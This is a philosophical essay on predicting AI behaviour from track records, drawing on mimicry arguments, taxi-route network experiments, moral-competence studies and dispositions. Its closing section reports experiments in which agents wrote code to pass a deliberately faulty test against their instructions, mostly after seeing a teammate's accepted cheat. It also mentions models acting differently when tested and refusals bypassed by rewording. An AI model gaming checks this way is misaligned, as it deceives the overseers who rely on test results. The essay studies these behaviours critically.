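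This doesn't affect Block's argument, which needs only a machine that is possible in principle, but it matters for predicting real systems. Suppose a real table can hold 10¹⁵ of the 10⁶⁰ possible conversations. If the judge picked one at random, the chance that the table contained it would be one in 10⁴⁵. A system that got through even one such conversation would almost certainly be doing something more general than looking up whole conversations. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended conversational tests along these lines in 2007. The argument is weaker in practice, because people don't choose their remarks at random and common exchanges recur. Still, success across varied conversations is good evidence against the crudest kind of mimicry.

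### The octopus and the horse

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a mimic that fails. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

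The octopus does well with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea, as B often did when A described an invention. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and nothing in B's old messages will help it answer.

Bender and Koller use the story to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a message about a bear and got fluent but useless replies. Current models usually offer sensible advice, because they have trained on a great deal of writing about bears. The bear is therefore no longer a new case for them, though this doesn't settle whether they understand the advice.

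Clever Hans, a horse, became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for tapping out answers with his hoof when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions about arithmetic, dates and music. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and stood where he could see them, and nearly always wrong otherwise. Pfungst also found that, without realising it, people leaned forward slightly when Hans began to tap and raised their heads a little when he reached the right number. By making these movements on purpose, Pfungst could start and stop the tapping without asking a question.

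Hans could handle new subjects, which the octopus could not have done. As long as the questioner knew the answer, he could correctly answer a sum he had never heard before, or a question about a subject no horse could know anything about. Because he attended to people's heads, his behaviour carried over very well to new questions, though not to questioners who didn't know the answer. According to premise 3, nothing in a mimic can make its behaviour carry over to new questions.

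Whether a circumstance counts as new therefore depends on how the mimic works. A spectator who thought Hans could do arithmetic would have predicted his answers well for years, then made a very bad prediction when Pfungst tested him. After the tests, an observer who watched the questioner's head could predict when Hans would stop tapping, even when his answer would be wrong.

### Following the statistics of words

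Philosophers who think that language models are mimics usually have something like the octopus in mind. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) gives a careful version of this view. Titus proposes that a system understands language only if the meanings of its inner states explain what it does, a condition called the Functioning Criterion. If some other property of those states explains its behaviour better, the system is not sensitive to meaning, however sensible its words look.

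Titus thinks that language models fail this condition. One of the simplest is Word2Vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers to predict which words appear near one another. "Policeman" and "man" get similar numbers because both can appear in sentences such as "The policeman found the suspect". This similarity concerns where people put the words, and it often matches a similarity in meaning because people place words according to what they mean. Titus argues that more advanced models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, succeed in the same general way, and their behaviour "piggybacks on human capacities for meaningful language use".

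In 2023, Titus left open the possibility that a model might become sensitive to meaning as a way of making better predictions. Titus agreed that the way to find out is to test what happens inside a model, but thought the existing evidence about BERT was weak. Researchers have since collected much more evidence of this kind, including the experiments that Beckmann and Queloz bring together, which makes it harder to maintain that word statistics always explain a model's behaviour better than anything about the world does.

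But suppose Titus is right about some model. The connection between words and their meanings is among the most stable features of a language. People will go on writing "Paris" near "the capital of France", and a system that follows this pattern will go on giving the right answer. Like the forecaster who watches only the barometer needle, it will do well until something separates the words from what they usually mean.

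An old riddle shows how a system could mimic understanding. A boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle so that the father survives and is the surgeon, a system that relies on the usual pattern of words may still answer "his mother".

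### The mimicry dilemma

These examples suggest a dilemma for the argument from understanding. If the mimicry holds when circumstances change, the mimic does what someone who understands would do, so we can predict its behaviour by working out what that person would do. If the mimicry breaks down, the mimic behaves differently, and testers can look for the circumstances in which this happens.

An observer doesn't have to know which of these will happen in order to make a prediction. Let *h* be the probability that the mimicry holds in a new case, and *u* the probability that someone who understands would give a particular answer there. If the two are independent, the observer should be at least

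*h* × *u*

confident that the mimic will give that answer. Suppose a caller asks Paul about a new drug. The observer is 95 percent confident that Ruth would tell the caller to avoid alcohol, and 80 percent confident that Paul's answer will match hers. The observer should then be at least 76 percent confident that Paul will say the same. It could be more, because Paul might give this warning about every drug he doesn't recognise.

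This is well below the observer's 95 percent confidence about Ruth, as we would expect from the weak conclusion, but the observer still has a substantial basis for a prediction. To defend the strong conclusion, someone would have to argue that the observer can never have any reason to put *h* at 80 percent or any other figure. Pfungst had excellent reasons for different figures in different conditions, because he had tested Hans in each.

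The part of the dilemma about testing is less secure, because a tester has to think of the circumstances in which the mimic will fail, and the 1904 commission didn't. People testing von Osten's horse had only a few possible cues to investigate, whereas a language model can be used in millions of ways. It therefore helps to look at how well testers have done with a real system that almost never failed in ordinary use.

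### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained neural networks to give directions in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as north, east or southwest, and the networks learned to predict the next move. The training data included no map. Some networks trained on the shortest routes between two points, some on the shortest routes after the researchers varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on routes made of random moves.

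All of the networks seemed to have learned the city's streets. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes for new pairs of places were possible on the real streets, and 97 percent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest available. The researchers then introduced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. The network had to continue from there, and a route to the destination always remained. The percentage of valid routes changed as follows.

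| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The result in the second column is worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, a typical route has a 32 percent chance of including at least one. About 34 percent of the routes went wrong, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin nearly any route.

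Before the detours, the three networks, like Ruth and Paul, had nearly identical records but very different prospects. Someone who knew how the networks had been trained could have guessed which one would handle them. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so two of the networks had no examples of recovering from one, whereas wandering routes are full of turns away from the destination. The network trained on wandering routes was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had about 40 times as much data. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network trained on imitated traffic was just as large and did as badly as the smaller one.

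The ordinary test, which checks whether the next turn is legal, didn't reveal the difference because it is too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues explain why with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

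The researchers therefore designed harder tests that compare which turns a network allows after different routes. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible afterwards. If the routes end in different places, some sequence of turns should be possible after one but not the other. The networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route found only 20 and 24 percent of these differences, while the one trained on wandering found practically all of them. These tests use only the networks' outputs and identified the fragile networks without testing them on detours, so behavioural evidence could reveal the weakness once the researchers knew what to test.

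Even the network trained on wandering did poorly on one test, often treating two routes to the same place as if they allowed different continuations. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map of the city.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate pattern of activity for almost every intersection, and could read the taxi's current position from these patterns at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections. In one experiment to test whether the network used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection near the destination.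 The network usually chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. Another pattern indicated the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

This network had a good map, but it sometimes misjudged where on the map the taxi was. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the right one weakens, the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happened mostly on long, difficult journeys. The signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. Repeated detours push the taxi into this situation, which made up only 0.1 percent of ordinary training conditions. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true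 position throughout the journey, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent.

They also found that the network gave similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues had reported a similar tendency in several networks and took it as a sign of shallow learning. Beckmann and colleagues argue that it can be useful, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. Their results were much worse for the networks trained on shortest routes. They could reliably read the position for only 13 to 17 percent of intersections, and these networks completed almost none of the journeys with detours.

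The taxi research supports the dilemma more than it supports the argument from understanding. Researchers could find the circumstances in which the networks failed, and could later explain why. But finding them took a deliberate search, and the explanation for the wandering network's failure came two years after the failure was discovered. Until someone tried detours or the harder tests, a confident prediction of a network's performance on a day of roadworks would have been a bad one.

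### Systems selected for passing tests

Nobody had trained the taxi networks to do well with detours, so their results were informative. But developers of commercial language models often train a model, test it, adjust it and test it again, then release the version that does best. A defender of the argument from understanding can say that such a system would pass the tests whether or not it understood anything, so passing them is weak evidence.

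This is a case of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to become less informative once people start aiming at it. Suppose the hospital tests applicants for its telephone line with secret questions. Someone like Ruth has a 95 percent chance of passing and someone like Paul has a 5 percent chance. If the hospital begins with no idea which kind of applicant it has, a pass should make it 95 percent confident that the applicant understands pharmacology. Now suppose that the questions leak and Paul memorises them, so that his chance of passing rises to 90 percent. The same calculation gives

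0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51,

and the hospital has learned almost nothing about whether the applicant understands.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews raise a similar difficulty about sentience, the capacity to have feelings, and call it the gaming problem. If an injured crab tends its wound and gives up a good shelter to avoid further harm, this is some evidence that it feels pain, because the crab can't have learned the behaviour from descriptions of pain. A language model has trained on a vast amount of human writing about feelings, and developers reward it for responses that people like, so it could produce the usual signs of sentience without being sentient. Birch and Andrews suggest looking for evidence in how a system works, where training on human text is less likely to produce misleading signs.

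The gaming problem is more serious for sentience than for prediction. Researchers can check a prediction about a model's behaviour against what it later does, but no later event will reveal whether it felt anything. If its behaviour is not good evidence of sentience, they have to look elsewhere. If Paul passes the leaked test, the hospital should not infer that he understands pharmacology, but it can still infer that he will answer those questions correctly when callers ask them. Likewise, a system that developers selected for passing a test will probably pass it again.

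Goodhart's law weakens predictions about circumstances that differ from the test. Paul's high score would normally suggest that he could deal with a new drug, but not once the questions have leaked. The hospital can recover some evidence by writing new questions after Paul has finished memorising. Failures remain informative, since a system that fails a test it trained to pass is unlikely to do well on a harder one. None of this helps if a system can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a separate problem.

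The objection therefore supports the weak conclusion but not the strong one. It limits what we can infer from a good score about unfamiliar cases, and the limit depends on how closely the developers trained the system on that kind of test.

### Moral performance and moral competence

The difference between understanding and mimicking it matters for moral judgement, because people may soon want to rely on AI systems in situations that no tester has foreseen. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which requires giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Moral competence in this sense is closer to what philosophers mean by understanding than to getting things right across a range of cases.

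Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling understanding from mimicry the "facsimile problem". A model might condemn a lie because it considered who the lie would hurt, or because it has seen many similar stories in which someone condemned a lie. They think the difference matters for prediction. Showing competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", in words quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, that existing tests focus too much on verdicts and too little on the reasoning behind them.

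Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, looked at the reasoning. They gave six language models and a group of ordinary people 12 short moral dilemmas from published research, and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them and reach a judgement. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers expressed the results as a number, β, for each model. The chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the ordinary person's is

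*e*^β / (1 + *e*^β),

so a β of zero means an even chance. Four of the six models were significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features. The best, GPT-4o, had a β of 0.33, which corresponds to winning 58 percent of comparisons.

Published moral dilemmas usually leave out irrelevant detail and use words like "steal" that show the reader what is at stake. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories with less loaded language and plenty of irrelevant detail. This time no model was significantly better than ordinary people at finding the morally relevant features, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it went from winning about 53 percent of comparisons to winning about 41 percent. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than anyone else.

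This looks like mimicry failing in new circumstances, but the experiment can't show the cause. The second set of stories had more irrelevant details than the first and was absent from the models' training data. The models may have had trouble with the extra details, or they may have lost the advantage of having seen the dilemmas before. Twelve stories is also a very small sample.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, separated these possibilities using 1,000 new cases and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an old chat about something else. A program measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. The average similarity was between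 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models found much the same features with the additions as without them. A very small model from 2024, included as a check, often scored no higher than the unrelated cases.

The newer models are therefore much harder to distract, at least when asked to list what matters. Kilov, Guyot and their colleagues point out that a stable list need not be a good one. A program that answered "harm, fairness and honesty" in every case would get a perfect score. The researchers did not compare the new lists with human ones, and they relied on earlier studies for the claim that models do well without noise.

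In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) revisited a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written detailed marking criteria. When three leading models wrote ordinary essays about 100 of these dilemmas, the essays met about 70 percent of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had been listing everything a good answer might mention and the models had not. When the models wrote marking criteria too, theirs covered between 84 and 89 percent of what the philosophers' did. Zhu and Lazar say this doesn't settle whether the models make moral judgements for the right sort of reasons.

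One reason for caution is that four small models did almost as well, covering between 81 and 86 percent. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave a version of one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, simple choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them, after a short irrelevant story. Unpleasant stories, such as one about a foul smell, lowered the probability that it would choose the moral option by an average of 30 percentage points. A model that can list most of what philosophers think matters may still be influenced by irrelevant details when it chooses.

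This supports Haas and colleagues' view that appropriate answers on one kind of test are not enough to predict moral conduct elsewhere, but it doesn't make the conduct unpredictable. In the simple cases, Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant stories generally pushed models towards breaking moral rules and disapproving of other people, so a forecaster who knew about the story could allow for its effect. In longer and messier dilemmas from an online forum, the stories still changed the models' verdicts, but not in a consistent direction. Three of the four models in the main experiments were small, and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so the results may not apply to the best current models. Understanding doesn't necessarily prevent such influences either. In some experiments, people were more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower, although critics dispute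 these findings.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay about this research, the philosopher Seth Lazar comes close to endorsing premise 4 for incoherent systems. He argues that nobody can trust an incoherent agent to act ethically in circumstances unlike its training, because its beliefs and dispositions there may have no predictable relation to the ones it showed before. He and his colleagues measured coherence by asking models to choose one statement from each pair. They made one of the two statements more attractive over seven steps and checked whether the model chose it more often at each step. A model with only its initial training on text scored 10 percent, and the best finished models scored between 70 and 80 percent.

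The models were more coherent about the subjects their developers had concentrated on in training. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a stable character that doesn't extend far beyond those subjects, but he has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's good record on familiar moral questions would be a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar ones. But a forecaster who knew which subjects the training had covered would know where to be less confident.

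## Dispositions and how behaviour is evidence for them

According to premise 3, a mimic has nothing that could take the place of understanding and make its behaviour carry over to later cases. The most direct reply is that prediction needs only a stable disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Many things have stable dispositions without understanding anything. Sugar, for example, dissolves in tea on Tuesday just as it did on Monday.

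This refutes premise 3 as a general claim, but sugar is an easy case because it behaves much the same way in any cup of tea, and chemists know why. It is harder to say how much an observer can learn about a complicated system's dispositions by watching it, especially under only one set of conditions.

### Ryle's inference tickets

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) calls a statement that attributes a disposition, such as "This lump of sugar is soluble", an inference ticket. Anyone who holds the ticket is entitled to infer that the lump will dissolve from the fact that someone has dropped it into water. The inference applies to any water at any time, including cases that nobody has observed. The statement doesn't report anything that is happening to the lump now. Similarly, if we know that a sleeping man knows French, we can expect him to make sense of a French telegram tomorrow.

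A claim about a disposition allows for exceptions. We don't take back the claim that a man knows French because he fails to answer when drunk or in a panic, or because he mistranslates a technical treatise. We expect only that he will usually cope with most everyday French. Ryle thinks the claim is vague but no less useful for it.

Ryle points out that we use dispositional terms just as much for "animals, insects, crystals and atoms" as for people. Paul, with his memorised list, has dispositions too. If he always answers questions about an unfamiliar drug with the reply for the drug with the most similar name, an observer who notices this can infer how he would answer questions about drugs not yet on the market.

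Ryle also separates capacities from tendencies. He treats knowing something as a capacity to get things right, and believing it as a tendency to act in certain ways. A skater who merely believes the ice is thin will keep to the edge and warn others, just like one who knows it. A tendency makes its owner predictable but not necessarily competent, so an observer can rely on it without crediting the owner with any capacity. In Ryle's example, anyone who knows that the dog Fido tends to howl when the moon shines can predict that he will howl on the next moonlit night.

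Some dispositions support a much wider range of predictions than others. If someone is a cigarette smoker, we can predict roughly one sort of action, but if someone is greedy, we can predict many different sorts. Words that people apply to AI systems, such as "helpful" and "honest", are more like "greedy". A tester who has seen a system answer factual questions truthfully has direct evidence of one kind of honesty. To predict that the system will also admit its own mistakes, the tester needs some reason to think that the two behaviours occur together.

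Things can also lose their dispositions. Ryle mentions rubber that began to lose its elasticity last summer. He doesn't think we need to find a hidden process behind a disposition before we can make inferences from it. People knew that wires conduct electricity without first discovering such a process, and if every inference needed one to justify it, the inference to that process would need another. This is a good argument against demanding to know how something works before making any prediction about it, but it is less helpful for predicting when the rubber will perish. Someone who knows what sunlight does to rubber can warn that a band will fail, which nobody could predict just from seeing it stretch and spring back a thousand times.

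### Finks, masks and technical mimicking

The idea that dispositions support predictions about unobserved cases suggests a definition, known as the simple conditional analysis:

*x* is disposed to *R* in *C* if and only if *x* would *R* were *C* to occur.

Here *x* is the object, *R* the response and *C* the conditions that trigger it. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. If this were right, a tester could in principle check for a disposition simply by bringing about *C* and watching for *R*. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample, and each shows a way that a good track record can mislead.

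In 1994, C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. Every test therefore produces a current, although the wire is dead whenever nobody is testing it. Anyone who relied on those tests after the device was removed would wrongly expect the wire to become live when touched. In general, a fink gives an object a disposition, or takes one away, in the conditions that would trigger that disposition.

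Volkswagen built something similar into its diesel cars. The software detected the driving pattern of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then down again on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars were emitting up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had passed their tests for years without needing to understand anything.

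A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks the response. A fragile glass surrounded by packing material will survive a blow, but it is still fragile and will break if someone unpacks and drops it. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison that is disposed to kill but wouldn't if the victim took an antidote. A filter that deletes dangerous instructions from a language model's answers is also a mask. Users see a clean record, from which they may learn very little about what the model would write without the filter.

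The third counterexample involves a styrofoam dish and an imaginary person, the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up any dish he hears someone strike. If someone strikes this dish, it will end up in pieces, but it isn't fragile. Philosophers say that the Hater mimics the effect of fragility. In this technical sense of mimicking, something outside the object produces the response. Paul is a mimic in a different sense, because he produces his own answers. It would be a case of technical mimicking if a pharmacist sat beside Paul and passed him a note whenever a caller mentioned a new drug. Paul would then seem able to deal with new drugs, but only while the pharmacist was there.

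Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, defend the simple analysis by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, not simply when struck. This dispute matters little to a forecaster, since everyone expects the glass to survive in its box and break outside it. But the forecaster does need a description of the conditions that mentions the packing.

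Critics object that adding "under normal conditions" to the definition doesn't deal with all these cases unless someone says which conditions are normal. Without that, they argue, the definition means only that the glass would break if struck, except when it wouldn't. The same objection applies to a company that promises its AI system will follow instructions in normal use but doesn't say which uses are normal, because no failure could then show that the company was wrong.

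David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer an analysis that allows for degrees. They hold that an object is disposed to respond in *C* if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of *C*. A few cases with packing material or a hostile bystander then don't rule out the disposition. This suits language models, which can answer the same question differently on different occasions. But it is hard to decide how to count the possible cases and how much weight to give each one, and testers face the same difficulty in practice. If a model behaves well in 95 percent of the cases in a test, that figure applies to the cases the tester chose, and later users will present different ones.

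### Why a causal basis supports projection

David Lewis responded to Martin by defining dispositions partly in terms of an object's intrinsic properties. On his analysis, slightly simplified, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property *B* such that, if someone struck it and it kept *B* for long enough, the blow and *B* together would cause it to break. The dead wire has no such property when nobody is touching it, so it doesn't count as live. Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that this solves the problem of finks but not the problem of masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break.

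Philosophers call Lewis's property *B* the causal basis of a disposition, the inner structure that makes the response follow the trigger. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that every disposition must have a causal basis in a deterministic world. If a glass is already determined to break when struck, something about the glass must combine with the blow to make it break.

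A causal basis gives an observer a reason to project a record onto new cases. Suppose every dropped glass jar of a certain make has broken. If the structure of the glass caused those breakages, the next jar has the same structure, and nothing interferes when it hits the floor, then it should break too. In each counterexample, one of these conditions fails. In technical mimicking, the structure didn't produce the earlier responses. With a fink, the structure changes when the trigger occurs, and with a mask, something interferes. An observer who worries that a record is misleading can therefore check these three conditions.

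The causal basis of a disposition need not be any kind of understanding. Paul's is whatever in his brain stores the list, and LOOK-UP's is its table of falls and the rule for filling gaps. Premise 3 is therefore false if it is read as requiring only regular conduct.

An observer doesn't always need to know the basis of a disposition to predict behaviour from it. People cooked with sugar for centuries before anyone could explain why it dissolves. Some philosophers think an electron's charge has no deeper structure, yet physicists predict electrons' behaviour very accurately. Knowing the basis helps most when conditions change, because it can show which changes matter. It can also help an observer decide which of the many patterns that fit a finite record to extend, a problem that Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke made famous.

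In one respect, past behaviour is a better guide to a language model's future behaviour than to a person's. A person may forget half of a memorised list over the summer, but a finished model's numerical settings stay the same until someone changes them, and every copy has the same settings. If an unaltered model behaves differently from one day to the next, the cause must be its input, the software around it, or the randomness that most models use when choosing words. That narrows the search considerably, although the input can vary in an enormous number of ways.

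### What a model is able to do

A defender of the argument could instead adopt the other reading of premise 3, that nothing in a mimic would make it keep getting things right. To assess that claim, we need to know how having an ability differs from having produced a run of correct answers.

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning models without assuming that models try to do anything. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across a range of questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the request and the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities.

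They suggest a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when someone alters the question in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model replies "57", which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that was adding would reply "58", but this one will still reply "57". Its first answer was right by coincidence, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

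Coincidences like this can last a long time. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who seems to tell Ming vases from forgeries but is actually sorting them by condition. He scores perfectly because the forgeries in this collection happen to be the damaged vases. That score would be a poor reason to hire him for another collection. A tester could discover how he sorts the vases by showing him a chipped Ming vase and a flawless fake.

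This account doesn't mention understanding, and Harding and Sharadin stay neutral on whether language models are agents. The account therefore allows for a system that understands nothing but can still get new cases right, and not by coincidence. If a defender replies that any system with this ability understands its subject, then "understanding" just means having the ability, and the circularity objection to premise 1 applies again.

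Knowing what a model can do is only part of knowing what it will do. A model that solves a problem only when the user asks it to work step by step has the ability, because success under one favourable set of conditions is enough. Predicting its answers to ordinary users also requires knowing how they phrase their questions. Because one success is enough to show an ability, showing that a model has one is much easier than showing that it lacks one. People have often got models to produce harmful material by rewording refused requests. In Ryle's terms, a long record of refusals is evidence that the model tends to refuse, but not that it can't comply.

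### How consistent people are

If understanding made behaviour carry over from one situation to another, we might expect people to be very consistent in matters they understand well. Honesty is a good test, since even young children know what cheating is. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. For example, some children could change their answers while marking their own tests, and some could keep coins they were using in a puzzle.

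Hartshorne and May then checked whether children who were honest on one test were also honest on others. The usual figure for the average correlation between different tests of honesty is about 0.23, where 0 would mean that one test was no guide to another and 1 would mean that both ranked the children identically. A child who cheated in an exam was only slightly more likely than other children to take the money. Children behaved much more consistently when they faced the same temptation again.

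The psychologist Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* made results like these the centre of a debate. He later recalled that researchers since Hartshorne and May had assumed that a stable personality would show up as a stable ranking, so that the most conscientious person in one situation would also be the most conscientious in others. He concluded that they had been "looking in the wrong places".

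Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had expected too much from single observations. He had people record their feelings and behaviour for several weeks, and found that one day predicted another poorly, while an average over many days predicted the average over many other days well. Any single measurement contains some error, and these errors tend to cancel out when many measurements are combined. Rushton (1983) applied this principle of aggregation to moral character, among other subjects.

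A formula named after Charles Spearman and William Brown shows how large the effect is. If single tests have an average correlation of *r* with one another, then the average of *k* tests has a reliability of

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* at 0.23 and ten tests, *R* is 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. Children's averages over ten tests should therefore correlate at about 0.75 with their averages over ten more tests of the same general kind.

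Aggregation helps much less, however, in predicting what the child will do on one particular occasion. The correlation between the average of *k* tests and a single new test is √(*r* × *R*).

| Tests observed | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The figure in the last column cannot exceed √0.23, or about 0.48, however many tests the forecaster observes. Epstein's reply therefore supports confident predictions about how honest a child will be over a term compared with other children, but not about whether the child will cheat on Friday.

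The formula also assumes that the new tests are of the same kind as the old ones. An average of ten tests that all involved marking one's own exam would be a good guide to behaviour in exams but could still be a poor guide to behaviour with money. Mischel accepted that people's behaviour is quite stable over time but still doubted that it is consistent across situations. In later research at a summer camp, he and Yuichi Shoda found that children had stable individual patterns. One child might regularly become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when another child teased him, and a second child might do the reverse. Two such children could have the same average level of aggression, but an observer who knew their patterns could predict their behaviour much better than one who knew only the average.

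Under the conditional analysis, these patterns are dispositions, each with its own trigger and response. They also suggest that understanding contributes less to everyday predictions than the argument from understanding implies. A defender of that argument can fairly say that honesty is a tendency and understanding is a capacity, so a child may understand what honesty requires and still not do it. But many of the predictions people care about concern tendencies. A bank asks whether an applicant repaid earlier loans in order to predict whether they will repay a new one, not to find out whether they understand debt.

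### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Recent experiments with AI agents show how badly a record of past behaviour can mislead when it leaves out an important trigger. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test deliberately required a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to get past the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

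Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, a model from OpenAI. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a file of code their teammates had submitted, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Four percent of agents cheated when the file contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent when they saw a cheat that the check had accepted.

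The model's settings were the same throughout, so the causal basis of its dispositions hadn't changed. The agents who worked alone already had a disposition to cheat when they saw a cheat accepted, but nothing in their circumstances had triggered it. An observer who had watched 1,000 agents work alone would know the rate of cheating in those conditions to within about 1.6 percentage points, but would still not know what the agents would do in a team.

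Once Vaid had identified the trigger, the agents became easy to predict. If *q* is the proportion of team agents who will see an accepted cheat, the overall rate of cheating should be about

0.94 × *q* + 0.04 × (1 − *q*).

The figure is 13 percent if one agent in ten sees a cheat and 49 percent if half do. A manager who knows what a particular agent has seen can be over 90 percent confident either way.

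It took several more experiments to find out what the agents were responding to. They may have treated the label as permission. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. The teammate's code may also have shown them how to cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated, which is hard to explain by permission alone. Both explanations are probably partly right, but they lead to different predictions about, for example, a team that can see the labels but not the code.

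Asking only about one agent's disposition may even be misleading. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he came near it. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together have a disposition. Similarly, a tendency to cheat can belong to a team of agents together with their shared file, and testing the agents one at a time will not reveal it.

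Vaid cites research showing that people break rules more often when they see signs that others have broken them, and those people usually understand the rules. The agents that dropped the rule against cheating because of a label did something similar. Their behaviour therefore doesn't settle whether they understood the rule, although it was in every agent's instructions and a defender of the argument from understanding might say that only a mimic would drop it because of a label.

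The effect also varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. If new cases are like those 84, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of cheating is below about 3.5 percent. New cases may differ, though. In a different setting, other researchers found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A ranking of models by honesty may therefore be no more stable across situations than Hartshorne and May's ranking of children.

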